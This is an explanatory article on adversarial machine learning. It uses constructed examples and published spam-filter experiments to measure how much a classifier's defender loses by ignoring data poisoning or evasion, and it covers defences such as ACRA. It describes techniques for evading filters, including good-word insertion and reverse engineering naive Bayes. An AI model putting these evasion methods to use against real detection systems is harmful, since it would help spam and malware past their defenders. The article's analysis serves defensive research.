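# How much a classifier loses when its defender does not know of data poisoning or evasion

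## Why the unaware decision differs from the optimal one

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of several classes based on measured features. Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud monitors often use two classes, harmless and malicious. Most classifiers learn their rule from training data, which are items whose class the designer knows. An algorithm fits a rule to these items, and the rule then labels new ones. This procedure assumes stationarity, meaning that new items come from the same probability distribution as the training data. People who profit from the classifier's errors have a reason to break that assumption. A spammer can reword his messages, and if the filter learns from users' reports, he can also file false ones.

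The study of such interference is called adversarial machine learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter while leaving it readable. They object to dating the field from 2014, when work on deep neural networks made it famous by showing that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel it.

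An attack can hurt a defender in two ways. It can make the classes harder to tell apart, so that even a defender who knew all about the attack would make more mistakes. It can also leave the defender applying a rule suited to conditions other than the ones she faces. Only the second harm comes from ignorance, and measuring it requires specifying exactly what the defender decides and what information she uses.

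### Classification as a choice

An item has features x and true class y, and the defender gives it a label a. The utility u(a, y) is the value to her of choosing a when the true class is y. She uses the clean training data D to compute p(y | x, D), the probability of each class given features x, and picks the label with the highest expected utility, Σ u(a, y) p(y | x, D), summed over the classes y. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) set the problem up this way in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*. They point out that under 0-1 utility (or 0-1 loss), where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the rule reduces to choosing the most probable class. In this case, the defender is minimising her error rate.

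A false negative is a malicious item accepted as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless item flagged as malicious. These errors are seldom equally bad. If losing a genuine email is ten times as bad as reading a piece of spam, the best filter flags a message only when the probability of spam exceeds 10/11, about 91%. The reasoning below holds for any utilities, but the numbers use 0-1 loss unless stated otherwise.

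### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning means changing the training data so that the learned classifier errs. The attacker may add, alter, relabel, delete or repeat records, and the defender receives D′ instead of the original data D. Evasion means changing an input after training so that the classifier errs. The defender then receives x′ instead of the original input x. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Older papers use the terms causative attacks, which affect the learning stage, and exploratory attacks, which change only the inputs to a finished classifier.

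Attackers also have different goals. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets malicious items through while the system otherwise works as usual, so the damage consists of false negatives. In an availability violation, the attacker tries to make the system useless to its legitimate users, and false positives serve that goal as well as false negatives do.

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, consider a spam filter whose features record whether words are present or absent, and set the budget as the maximum number of words the spammer may insert or disguise in each message. For images, a common budget is a maximum change to any one pixel. Attackers also face practical limits. A malicious program, for example, must still work after its author disguises it.

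For poisoning, the corresponding quantity is the poisoning rate, the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls. It means little without its denominator. Twenty per cent of the records labelled harmless is only ten per cent of a training set in which the two labels are equally frequent. Biggio and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing the distribution of each class as a mixture:

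p(x | y) = p(x | y, attacked) · p(attacked | y) + p(x | y, untouched) · p(untouched | y)

The untouched part keeps its original distribution, and p(attacked | y) is the fraction of class y that is attacked. The training data and the data in operation each have their own mixture, because an attacker may reach one without reaching the other. Evasion also requires an attack model, a probability distribution p(x′ | x, y) over what the attacker turns an input x into. This distribution usually depends on the class, since spammers, for example, disguise spam but not legitimate mail.

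### Three deciders

Three rules now stand side by side.

Clean classifier: argmaxₐ Σ u(a, y) p(y | x, D)

Unaware defender: argmaxₐ Σ u(a, y) p(y | x′, D′)

Aware defender: argmaxₐ Σ u(a, y) p(y | x′ and D′ received from an attacker)

The benchmark is the clean classifier, trained on D and applied to x as if no attack had occurred. The unaware defender uses the same formula, but with x′ and D′ in place of x and D. Even if she calculates correctly, her p is the probability that would hold if D′ were an untampered sample and x′ an untampered draw from the same source. Her choice is therefore a mismatched decision, meaning that it is optimal under the distribution she assumes but generally not under the real one. Rios Insua and colleagues classify this neglect of the attacker as a case of model misspecification, which means fitting a model that leaves out part of how the data arose.

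The aware defender asks how likely each class is, given that these data reached her through an attacker. Bayes' rule gives her the answer for the input:

p(y | x′ received) ∝ Σ p(x′ | x, y) p(x, y), summed over every original x that could have become x′

The defender also has to infer p(x, y) from D′, by averaging over the clean data sets from which the attacker could have made D′. As Rios Insua and colleagues note, if she knew exactly what the attacker had changed and could reverse it, she would recover x and D and decide just as the clean classifier does. Usually she knows neither the changes nor the originals, so she weighs the possibilities by their probability. Those probabilities depend on a model of the attack, and obtaining that model and judging how far to trust it is a separate estimation problem.

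Gallego and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the aware rule. They average p(y | x), the class probability of an original x, over the originals that could have produced x′. This average is exact only if x′ adds no information about the class once x is known. The condition fails when the attacker changes only malicious items, because any difference between x and x′ then means that the item is malicious. The sum above keeps this information because its attack model depends on y.

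### An example with two bell curves

This constructed example uses numbers chosen for easy checking. Each item has a single feature, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean −1 for harmless items and +1 for malicious ones. The two classes are equally common. The learner computes the average of each class in its training data, puts a threshold midway between them, and flags every item above it. This rule is optimal for classes of this shape. The training set is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

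Without an attack, the threshold lies at 0. A harmless item crosses it if it falls more than one standard deviation above its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. By symmetry, 15.9% of malicious items stay below it, so the overall error rate is also 15.9%.

Suppose the attacker poisons the data by adding records at +4, labeled harmless, until they make up 20% of all records with that label. The average for that label becomes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, and the threshold moves to 0.5. Fewer harmless items now fall above the threshold (6.7%), but 30.9% of malicious items fall below it. The error rate is the average of the two, 18.8%.

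In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and shifts every malicious item down by 0.5, his whole budget, so malicious items now centre on +0.5. With the threshold still at 0, the error is 23.4%. If he also poisons the training data, half of all malicious items get through and the error reaches 28.3%.

| Situation | Threshold | Harmless items flagged | Malicious items accepted | Error |
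|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Poisoning, unaware defender | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Evasion, unaware defender | 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Both, unaware defender | 0.5 | 6.7% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Both, aware defender | −0.25 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The two attacks together raise the error by 12.5 percentage points, more than the 10.4 points their separate rises add up to. The difference arises between 0 and 0.5, where poisoning makes the classifier accept items it would otherwise flag. Evasion increases the share of malicious items in this range from 15.0% to 19.1%, because the attacker pushes the densest part of their distribution towards it. Malicious items are half of all items, so the extra 4.2% of them adds 2.1 points to the error.

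The last row shows a defender who knows of both attacks. She discards the planted records, recovers the harmless mean of −1, accounts for the shift of the malicious mean to +0.5, and sets her threshold midway, at −0.25. She still makes more errors than the clean classifier did, because the class means are now 1.5 apart instead of 2. She cannot undo the shift, because the attacker moved only the malicious items and she doesn't know which ones those are. If he had moved every item by −0.5, she could have added 0.5 back to each.

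### Splitting the loss

The total loss is the unaware defender's error, or expected cost, minus the clean classifier's. It has two parts. The loss from the attack is the aware defender's error minus the clean classifier's, and it remains even when the defender knows of the attack. The loss from unawareness is the unaware defender's error minus the aware defender's, and it comes from the mismatch between the unaware defender's assumptions and the actual data.

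| Attack in the example | Total loss (points) | Cost of the attack | Cost of unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning only | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Evasion only | 7.5 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Both | 12.5 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

Evasion alone does more than twice as much damage as poisoning alone, but hardly any of that damage is due to the defender's ignorance. The damage from poisoning is entirely due to ignorance, because a defender who knew of the planted records would discard them and lose nothing. The two attacks together do 2.1 points more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and all of this excess is due to unawareness. These proportions are specific to the example and will not carry over to other data, but they show why a defender cannot work out how much she would gain from learning of the attacks from the total loss alone, which is what most experiments report.

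The loss from unawareness depends partly on the learning method the defender happens to use. The further away a value is, the more it shifts an average. If a share ε of the harmless-labelled records sits at position z, the threshold moves to ε(z + 1)/2, so an attacker who could place records at +99 would need only 1% of them to move it to 0.5. An equally unaware defender who used the median of each class would set the threshold at about 0.16 under the original poisoning, and her error would be 16.2% instead of 18.8%.

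Against a fixed attack, the unaware defender's expected utility cannot exceed the aware defender's. A fixed attack gives a fixed joint distribution of the true class y and what the defender receives, x′ and D′. For each pair (x′, D′), the aware defender picks the label with the highest expected utility under the true conditional probabilities. The unaware defender's label can at best match that utility for each pair, and therefore also on average over all pairs. The two defenders do equally well only if the unaware one also picks a best label for all pairs except a set with probability zero.

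The proof assumes that the aware defender's attack model is correct. A defender with the wrong model also makes a mismatched decision. If the defender in the example allowed for evasion that never took place, she would set her threshold at −0.25 for unshifted items, and her error rate would be 16.6% instead of 15.9%. That increase of 0.7 percentage points is about the same as the increase from overlooking the real evasion.

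#### When an attack makes the classes easier to separate

The cost of the attack has no such guarantee and can be negative. Suppose the attacker knows that the defender's threshold is at 0 and, to evade it, moves malicious items down by 6, further than necessary, so that they centre on −5. The unaware defender accepts practically all of them, and her error is 57.9%. An aware defender flags everything *below* −3, and her error is 2.3%. This is far better than the clean 15.9%, because the attack moved only the malicious items and left the two groups 4 apart, further than before. The cost of the attack is −13.6 points and the cost of unawareness is 55.7.

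If the attacker had altered items without regard to their class, no classifier could have done better on the altered items x′ than the clean classifier does on the originals x, at least where the clean classifier is optimal. The altered item x′ would then contain no information about the class that x lacks.

Real data add another possibility, because the clean classifier is often far from optimal. In a spam-filtering experiment, Rios Insua and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.9% for an aware filter under attack, against 88.6% for an ordinary filter on clean mail. They point to earlier work in which allowing for an adversary acted as regularisation, which kept the model from fitting accidents of its training data. But their attack changed only spam, which is another possible explanation, and the accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

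#### When the attacker reacts

So far we have assumed that the attack does not depend on what the defender does. In practice, an attacker may adapt to the defender's filter, and the optimal decision then depends on which of them moves first.

In a sequential, or Stackelberg, game, the defender commits to a rule d and the attacker responds after seeing it. An aware defender works out the attacker's best response r(d) to every rule and picks the rule with the highest expected utility after that response. She could still choose the unaware rule and get exactly what an unaware defender gets, so the loss from unawareness is still zero or more. However, she needs to foresee the attacker's responses. The usual models assume that she knows his aims exactly. Rios Insua and colleagues think this is unrealistic because attackers hide their aims, so they give her a probability distribution over his responses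 instead. The loss is then zero or more in expectation, provided that the distribution is right.

If both sides choose at the same time, the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own. Awareness can hurt the defender in this setting, as another constructed case illustrates. The attacker chooses between a light and a heavy disguise, and his gain is net of the effort the disguise takes.

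| Defender's rule | Light disguise | Heavy disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | error 10%, attacker gains 8 | error 30%, attacker gains 6 |
| Aware | error 5%, attacker gains 1 | error 20%, attacker gains 3 |

The aware rule has the lower error in both columns, so an informed defender uses it. The attacker expects this and chooses heavy disguise, which results in an error of 20%. A defender who does not know about disguises uses the unaware rule. The attacker then does better with light disguise, and the error is 10%. Unawareness therefore lowers the defender's error by 10 percentage points. An informed defender could also get 10% by committing to the unaware rule in advance, but in a simultaneous game she cannot do so credibly.

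The case depends on an attacker whose gain is not simply the defender's loss. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy would guarantee her at least as much as any single rule yields against its worst-case attack, which is the attack an unaware defender would face. Zero-sum is a strong assumption in security, where attackers have expenses of their own. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) instead models an adaptive attacker whose objective is not the reverse of the defender's.

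### When a wrong probability does no harm

For 0-1 loss there is a formula for the cost of unawareness against a fixed attack. Let η(x′) be the true probability that an item is malicious, given what the defender received. If she flags the item she errs with probability 1 − η, and if she accepts it she errs with probability η. The gap between the two is |2η − 1|. She pays it whenever her decision differs from the optimal one, and pays nothing otherwise:

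excess error = E[ |2η(x′) − 1| · 1{decision differs from the optimal one} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the items that actually arrive. In *Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error*, Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2024) give the excess at x, for any number of classes, as the true probability of the best class minus the true probability of the chosen class. They stress that the assumed distribution affects only the choice of label, while errors are counted under the true distribution.

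In the bell-curve example with both attacks, the unaware threshold is 0.5 and the optimal one is −0.25, so the decisions differ only for items between these values. About 21.7% of all items fall in this range. Malicious items that the unaware defender wrongly accepts make up about 13.7% of all items, and harmless items that the aware defender wrongly flags make up the other 8.0%. The unaware defender's excess error is therefore 13.7 − 8.0 = 5.7 percentage points, much less than 21.7, because most items in this range are hard to classify.

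An attack on 0-1 decisions does harm only where it moves the defender's estimated probability across the threshold of one half. Suppose that the unaware defender treats her poisoned class averages, 0 and 1, as the centres of two bell curves with standard deviation 1. She assigns an item received at 2 an 82% probability of being malicious, when the true probability is 97%. She would flag the item at either probability, so the mistake adds no errors. She assigns an item at 0 a probability of 38%, when the true probability is 59%. She therefore accepts an item that she should have flagged, which adds 2 × 0.59 − 1, or roughly 0.19, errors on average. The harm is greatest where the truth is nearly certain and the attack reverses the decision, as it did with the overdone disguise.

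When false negatives and false positives cause different losses, the decision threshold is no longer one half. If a false negative causes a loss of m and a false positive a loss of f, a wrong decision raises the expected loss by |mη − f(1 − η)|, which is zero at η = f/(m + f). For an email user who minds losing a message ten times as much as receiving a piece of spam, the threshold is about 91%, so an attack that lowers the probability of spam from 95% to 85% changes the decision, but one that lowers it from 80% to 20% does not. A defender who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which suspicious files an analyst should open first, is also harmed by errors that leave every label unchanged.

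In general, the excess error is at most twice the average distance between the assumed probability and the true one, η. This is because whenever the decisions differ, one half lies between the two probabilities, so |2η − 1| is at most twice the distance between them. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* studies rules that, like the unaware defender's, use an estimate of η in place of η. The margin condition limits how often η is close to one half, where a small error in the estimate is enough to flip the decision.

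Another upper bound on the excess error, which Yang and colleagues recall, is twice the total variation distance between the whole assumed distribution and the whole true one. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the example, the bound is 58 points, while the actual excess is 5.7. The bound is of little practical help here because it counts every discrepancy, including those far from any threshold.

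The bounds tighten when the classes hardly overlap. Yang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far an assumed distribution is from the true one, and the Bayes error, the error of the best possible rule. For a divergence of 0.01 (in natural logarithms), their general bound allows an excess error of up to about 14 percentage points. If the Bayes error is at most 1%, their refined bound lowers this to about 3. This condition applies to the distribution under attack, so the refined bound no longer helps when an evasion makes the classes overlap, as in the example.

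Wrong class frequencies alone can cause a mismatch. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (Yang, Eminyan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, covers the case where the assumed distribution is right about what each class looks like and wrong only about how common each class is. An attacker could cause this by deleting or repeating records at random within a class. For example, with the clean bell curves and a learner that, unlike the one above, uses class frequencies, an attacker could delete malicious records until they make up 20% of the data. Every remaining record is genuine and correctly labelled, but the learner's threshold moves to 0.69. If malicious items are still half of those that arrive, its error rises from 15.9% to 21.2%.

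### Why more data of the same kind do not help

A learner also makes errors without an attacker, because its sample is finite. In the clean example with 50 records of each class, the estimated threshold is typically off from the optimal value of 0 by about 0.1, which lowers accuracy by roughly 0.1 percentage points. With 5,000 records of each class, it is typically off by 0.01. These errors are random, so they have no consistent direction and average out as data accumulate.

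The errors an attacker introduces all favour him. If he keeps his 20% share of the harmless-labelled records, a larger sample brings the threshold closer to 0.5 and makes the defender more certain of the wrong value. Data of another kind, which he does not control, would help. If he has planted 250 records beside 1,000 honest ones and can plant no more, the threshold will have fallen back to about 0.006 once there are 100,000 honest ones.

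With evasion the training data are clean, so adding more of them only brings the learned threshold closer to 0, the best value for items as they were before the attacker changed them. The defender could retrain on correctly labelled items collected during operation, and the threshold would then settle at −0.25 even if she had never considered an attacker. But Biggio and colleagues point out that such retraining also exposes the training data to attack, because the attacker can influence some of the items she learns from.

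The defender won't learn of an attack from the usual checks either. Designers estimate a classifier's error by cross-validation, in which they train on part of their data, test on the rest, and repeat with different parts held back. Biggio and colleagues object that such methods assume the data's distribution stays the same, when an attack changes it. In the example, cross-validation on clean training data predicts an error of 15.9%, but the defender's error under evasion is 23.4%. On the poisoned data, with both labels equally frequent, it predicts 28.1%, because the planted records in the test data raise the measured error, while her error on unaltered items would be 18.8%. The 28.1% is close to her error under both attacks only by coincidence. A high estimate might make her look more closely at her data, but she would see much the same figure if the two classes were simply hard to tell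 apart.

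## A spam filter that does not expect inserted words

A spammer who has no access to a filter's training data can still change the messages he sends. The easiest change is to add a word, because his sales pitch stays intact and the reader can ignore the addition. Researchers call this good word insertion when the word is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. As in the evasion part of the bell-curve example, the filter learns from clean data and only the spam changes.

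### How one word flips a decision

Naive Bayes, a standard method of spam filtering, estimates how often each word in a dictionary occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then treats the words as independent of one another within each class. This is naive, since "credit" and "card" often appear together, but it reduces classification to a multiplication:

odds of spam = p(spam)/p(legitimate) × Π p(xᵢ | spam)/p(xᵢ | legitimate)

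Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, so absent words count as evidence too. Take a constructed dictionary of three words:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 8% | 5 | 0.65 |
| credit | 12% | 4% | 3 | 0.92 |
| meeting | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 1.24 |

If 39.4% of all mail is spam, the prior odds that a message is spam are 0.65. A message with "free" and "credit" but without "meeting" has odds of 0.65 × 5 × 3 × 1.24 = 12.1, which is a 92% probability of spam. If the spammer adds "meeting", the last factor becomes 0.05, and the odds drop to 0.49 and the probability to 33%, so under 0-1 utility the filter accepts the message.

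Suppose instead that the defender expects the insertion, and believes that a spammer whose message lacks "meeting" adds it with probability q. She then expects the word in a share 0.01 + 0.99q of spam, and still in 20% of legitimate mail. At q = 0.5, she calculates odds of 24.6 to 1 that the altered message is spam, a probability of 96%. She flags the message for any q above about 1.1%. This threshold is low because only 1% of spam contains "meeting" before the attack, so even a few altered messages greatly increase that share.

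The surer the defender is that spammers insert the word, the more its absence suggests a legitimate sender. Once q exceeds about 92%, she accepts the original message with "free" and "credit", which the ordinary filter flags.

### The loss on real mail

Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate the damage with an experiment from *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018). The experiment used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and represented each email by which of 54 words it contained. Naveiro and colleagues trained naive Bayes on 75% of the emails, tested it on the other 25%, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

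For each spam message in the test set, they simulated a spammer who could add at most one word. He gains 5 units of utility if the message gets through and loses 5 if the filter flags it. Inserting a word lowers his utility by 0.5 in either case. He knows how likely the defender is to flag each version of his message, and he sends the version with the highest expected utility.

The filter's accuracy fell from 0.886 on clean mail to 0.761 on attacked mail. Its false negative rate, the share of spam it accepted, rose from 0.19 to 0.50. The false positive rate stayed the same because nobody had altered the legitimate mail.

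Rios Insua and colleagues, in the 2020 version of their paper, print that false positive rate as 0.680, but the correct figure is almost certainly 0.068. Legitimate messages make up 60.6% of the collection, so a filter that flagged 68% of them would have an accuracy below 0.59. A rate of 0.068 fits both rows, since it implies accuracies of 0.884 and 0.762. Naveiro and colleagues also print 0.680, so the error probably began in their paper. They report 0.066 when they test the filter on the same collection against a spammer who could add two words, and the two runs should agree closely because legitimate mail is unaltered in both.

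The reported standard deviation of 0.25 for the false negative rate under attack is also somewhat suspect. It would mean that the damage varied widely from split to split, yet the standard deviation in the two-word run is only 0.022.

Naveiro and colleagues also varied the penalties for errors. In three further versions, a correct label was worth 1, a false negative −1, and a false positive −2, −5 or −10. These values raise the probability at which the filter should flag a message to 60%, 75% and 85%. A higher threshold makes the spammer's task easier because the word he inserts doesn't have to lower the message's spam probability as far. The unaware filter did worse as the penalty for false positives grew.

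Naive Bayes is not unusually fragile. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked four kinds of classifier on Spambase, with ten random splits:

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean mail | Accuracy on attacked mail |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 |
| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 |
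| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 |

The attack reversed the ranking, although the difference between naive Bayes and the neural network is too small to mean much. A designer who chose by accuracy on clean mail would have picked the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Under attack, the forest's accuracy was only about six percentage points higher than the 60.6% achieved by accepting every message.

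### Working back to the original message

Naveiro and colleagues propose a filter that accounts for the spammer's behaviour, called ACRA (adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis). Adversarial risk analysis is a way of advising one party to a conflict. It treats the opponent's choice as uncertain and derives probabilities for it by modelling the decision from the opponent's side.

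ACRA begins with ordinary naive Bayes, trained on clean data. When a message x′ arrives, the defender lists every original x that could have become x′. If the spammer can add at most one word, these are x′ itself and each version of x′ with one of its words removed, so a message with twelve dictionary words has thirteen possible originals. Under 0-1 utility she flags x′ if

p(spam) Σ w(x → x′) p(x | spam) > p(legitimate) p(x′ | legitimate)

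The sum runs over the possible original messages, and the weight w(x → x′) is the probability that a spammer with message x would turn it into x′. The right-hand side has no sum because legitimate senders do not disguise their mail. This is the aware rule with a specific attack model, and the calculation is the same as for "meeting", except that the defender has to work out q instead of assuming it.

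To find the weights, the defender models the spammer's choice. His expected utility from sending each version of a message depends on his gain if it gets through, his loss if the filter flags it, the penalty for inserting words, and how likely he thinks the filter is to flag it. She knows none of these exactly, so she gives each a probability distribution. In the experiment, the gain and the loss each had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the penalty per word lay anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. She draws one value for each quantity, finds the spammer's best choice given those values, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If he turns x into x′ in 300 of the 1,000 draws, the weight is 0.3.

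The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest of these quantities to model because it depends on what he thinks the defender expects of him, which depends on what he thinks she believes about his beliefs, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by centring his belief on the defender's own rough probability that the altered message is spam. A parameter k sets how far his belief may lie from that value, and a larger k represents a defender who knows less about the spammer.

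#### Results

With k at 0.1 and 0-1 utility, ACRA recovers all the accuracy that naive Bayes lost, and a little more:

| Filter and mail | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, clean | 0.886 | 0.068 (corrected) | 0.19 |
| Naive Bayes, attacked | 0.761 | 0.068 (corrected) | 0.50 |
| ACRA, attacked | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 |

If ACRA stands in for the aware defender, the attack accounts for −3.3 points of the total 12.5-point loss and the defender's unawareness accounts for 15.8. These are estimates for filters built on naive Bayes, and a better model of language might give a different split.

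The error rates suggest that ACRA's advantage over naive Bayes on clean mail comes from an attack that changed only spam, rather than from regularisation. The accuracies alone could not show this. About 3 points of the advantage come from fewer false positives, and only about half a point from fewer false negatives. In the simulation, the spammer loses little by inserting a word compared with what he stands to gain, so he almost always inserts one. ACRA therefore treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it. The defender in the example accepted a message without "meeting" for the same reason.

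Naveiro and colleagues write that ACRA outperforms naive Bayes on both attacked and clean data. But they compare ACRA on attacked mail with naive Bayes on clean mail, which is not evidence that ACRA would do better if both received clean mail. It might well do worse, because a filter that expects every spammer to add a word will let through too much spam that has no added word.

The gain over an unaware filter also appears in other collections. Naveiro and colleagues let the spammer add up to two words and used a faster version of ACRA that samples half of the possible originals:

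| Collection | Naive Bayes accuracy | ACRA accuracy | Naive Bayes false negatives | ACRA false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.724 | 0.904 | 0.601 | 0.187 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.305 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.057 |

In Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, inserting two words was enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. The reported error rates imply that about 26% of the Enron-Spam test mail and 17% of the Ling-Spam test mail was spam. A filter that accepted every message would therefore have had an accuracy of about 0.74 on Enron-Spam and 0.83 on Ling-Spam, higher than the unaware filter's on both.

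All these tests favour ACRA in one respect, because the simulated spammer's gains and costs were the averages of the distributions that the defender used to model him. The defender did not know the exact values, but she assumed the right kind of attack and her model of the spammer was correct on average.

### What the defender may assume about the spammer

ACRA grew out of an older model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in a paper also called *Adversarial Classification*, observed that defenders could only rebuild their filters by hand each time spammers learned to beat them. They proposed treating classification as a game between the filter's designer and an adversary. Gallego Alcalá describes their solution as three moves:

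1. The defender assumes that her data are clean and builds the best naive Bayes filter for them.
2. The attacker, who knows this filter, finds the cheapest change that gets each malicious item accepted.
3. The defender, who knows his costs, works out what he would turn every message into and builds the best filter against those changes.

The spammer's problem in the second move is easiest to state in logarithms, because the ratios in naive Bayes then add instead of multiplying. The message with "free" and "credit" has log-odds of 2.49, which he must lower to zero or below. Inserting "meeting" alone lowers them by 3.21, so he does that unless another sufficient change costs him less.

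Dalvi and colleagues' defender knows exactly what the attacker will do, so in ACRA's terms every weight is either 0 or 1. They report that their filter detected spam much better than an ordinary one. The model stops after the third move, although the players could go on responding to each other.

This approach assumes common knowledge: each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other side knows them too. Naveiro and colleagues acknowledge that Dalvi and colleagues themselves pointed out how strong this assumption is. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a real attacker does not start with perfect knowledge of the classifier. But they also gave efficient methods for reverse engineering linear classifiers, including naive Bayes when its features record only whether each word is present. It may therefore be reasonable to assume that a spammer who can test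 messages against a filter ends up knowing it well.

The defender has no comparable way to query the spammer about his costs. The Bayesian objection to the usual Stackelberg models, that attackers hide their aims, also applies here. Gallego and colleagues extend this objection to defence, law enforcement and competitive business.

Game theorists partly address this with games of incomplete information, in which each player has a private type that determines his payoffs, and the other player knows only how probable each type is. Rios Insua and colleagues object that the usual solution still requires both players to start from the same probabilities and to know that they do. A spammer and a filter designer have no reason to agree on these probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's own probabilities, since it is meant to advise her.

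The defender still has to estimate those probabilities, and her estimates may be wrong. Naveiro and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by moving the spammer's belief about the filter away from the value the defender assumed. They compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treats the assumed value as certain.

When the spammer behaved almost as assumed, the two filters performed about equally well as long as ACRA's k was small. A large k made ACRA worse because ACRA then allowed for uncertainty that did not exist. When the spammer's beliefs were further from the assumed value, the game-theoretic filter performed worse, but ACRA's accuracy stayed above 0.89 for every combination tried.

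Naveiro and colleagues concede that this test gave ACRA an advantage, because they drew the spammer's beliefs from the same family of distributions that ACRA uses. In a second test they added uniform random noise instead. ACRA was again more robust, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87. This is good evidence for representing uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs as a distribution. The tests did not cover a spammer who uses a kind of change the defender has not thought of, for which ACRA would have no weights.

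### Why a defender might choose her threshold at random

Game theory also addresses what the spammer does once he has studied the new filter, which a forecast of his behavior does not settle. A fixed rule always accepts the same messages, so he can search them for the most profitable one.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio model this problem as a game in which the defender does not know whether she faces an attacker or an ordinary user. An attacker chooses how to behave and earns a reward that depends on the behaviour, minus a fixed penalty if the defender detects him. The defender loses what he gains and is also penalised for false alarms. Both sides choose at the same time.

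They find that in most cases no fixed rule is part of an equilibrium. The defender should instead rank behaviours by how much an attacker would earn from them, draw a threshold at random, and flag everything at or above it. She loses nothing by ignoring all other rules. With 20 possible behaviours, this leaves her 21 thresholds to consider instead of over a million ways to decide which behaviours to flag.

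In a constructed example, three behaviours earn an attacker 2, 4 and 7, and he loses 10 if he is detected. Ordinary users choose these behaviours 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. One user in five is an attacker, and the defender loses 5 for each false alarm.

| Behaviour earns | Ordinary users | Attackers in equilibrium | Chance of a flag | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 0% | 2 |
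| 4 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 7 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 7 − 5 = 2 |

The defender produces these chances by setting the threshold at 4 with probability 20% and at 7 with probability 30%, and flagging nobody the other 50% of the time. The attacker then earns 2 whatever he does, so he gains nothing by studying her strategy. If she flagged either of the two more profitable behaviours more often, the benefit of the extra detections would exactly equal the harm from the extra false alarms.

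An unaware defender uses a different rule, flagging whatever is sufficiently more common among known attackers than among ordinary users. In the table, the behaviours that earn 4 and 7 are both twice as common among attackers, so they have the same likelihood ratio. The equilibrium defender flags the second two and a half times as often because the attacker gains more from it. Dritsoula and colleagues find the same pattern in general. Where the attacker risks detection, he copies the proportions of normal behaviour, which removes the differences an ordinary classifier relies on.

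Knowing about the attack cannot hurt the defender in this game, though it can in other simultaneous games. This is because the attacker has no effect on the loss from false alarms, so his incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

But the result does not apply directly to the inserted words. In the model, the attacker keeps his reward even if the defender detects him. Dritsoula and colleagues note that this excludes ordinary spam filtering, where the user never sees a flagged message. Their model suits malicious apps better, because an app's owner has often made money before the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that both sides know the payoffs, so the Bayesian objection applies to their model too. If the defender in the table were wrong about the attacker's rewards, her flagging probabilities would no longer make him indifferent, and he could exploit her mistake.

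### Later work

Spambase dates from 1999 and Naveiro and colleagues' experiment from 2018. An email reduced to 54 words contains far less information than a large mail provider can analyse today, so the percentages do not indicate the error rates of current filters. The original ACRA also needs p(x | y), the probability of a whole message given its class, which naive Bayes supplies but logistic regression and most neural networks do not.

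Gallego Alcalá avoided this limit by moving the attacker model into the training stage. On Spambase, his protected logistic regression and neural network reached accuracies of 0.946 and 0.960 on attacked mail, higher than the 0.931 and 0.937 that the unprotected versions reached on clean mail. He suggests regularisation as the likely reason.

Rios Insua and colleagues published their general framework in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2023. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, members of the same group, later took the attacker's perspective in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025). They note that most research on attacks had focused on classical models, and they give a general method for designing optimal evasion attacks against Bayesian ones.

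## Malware and image classifiers that receive altered inputs

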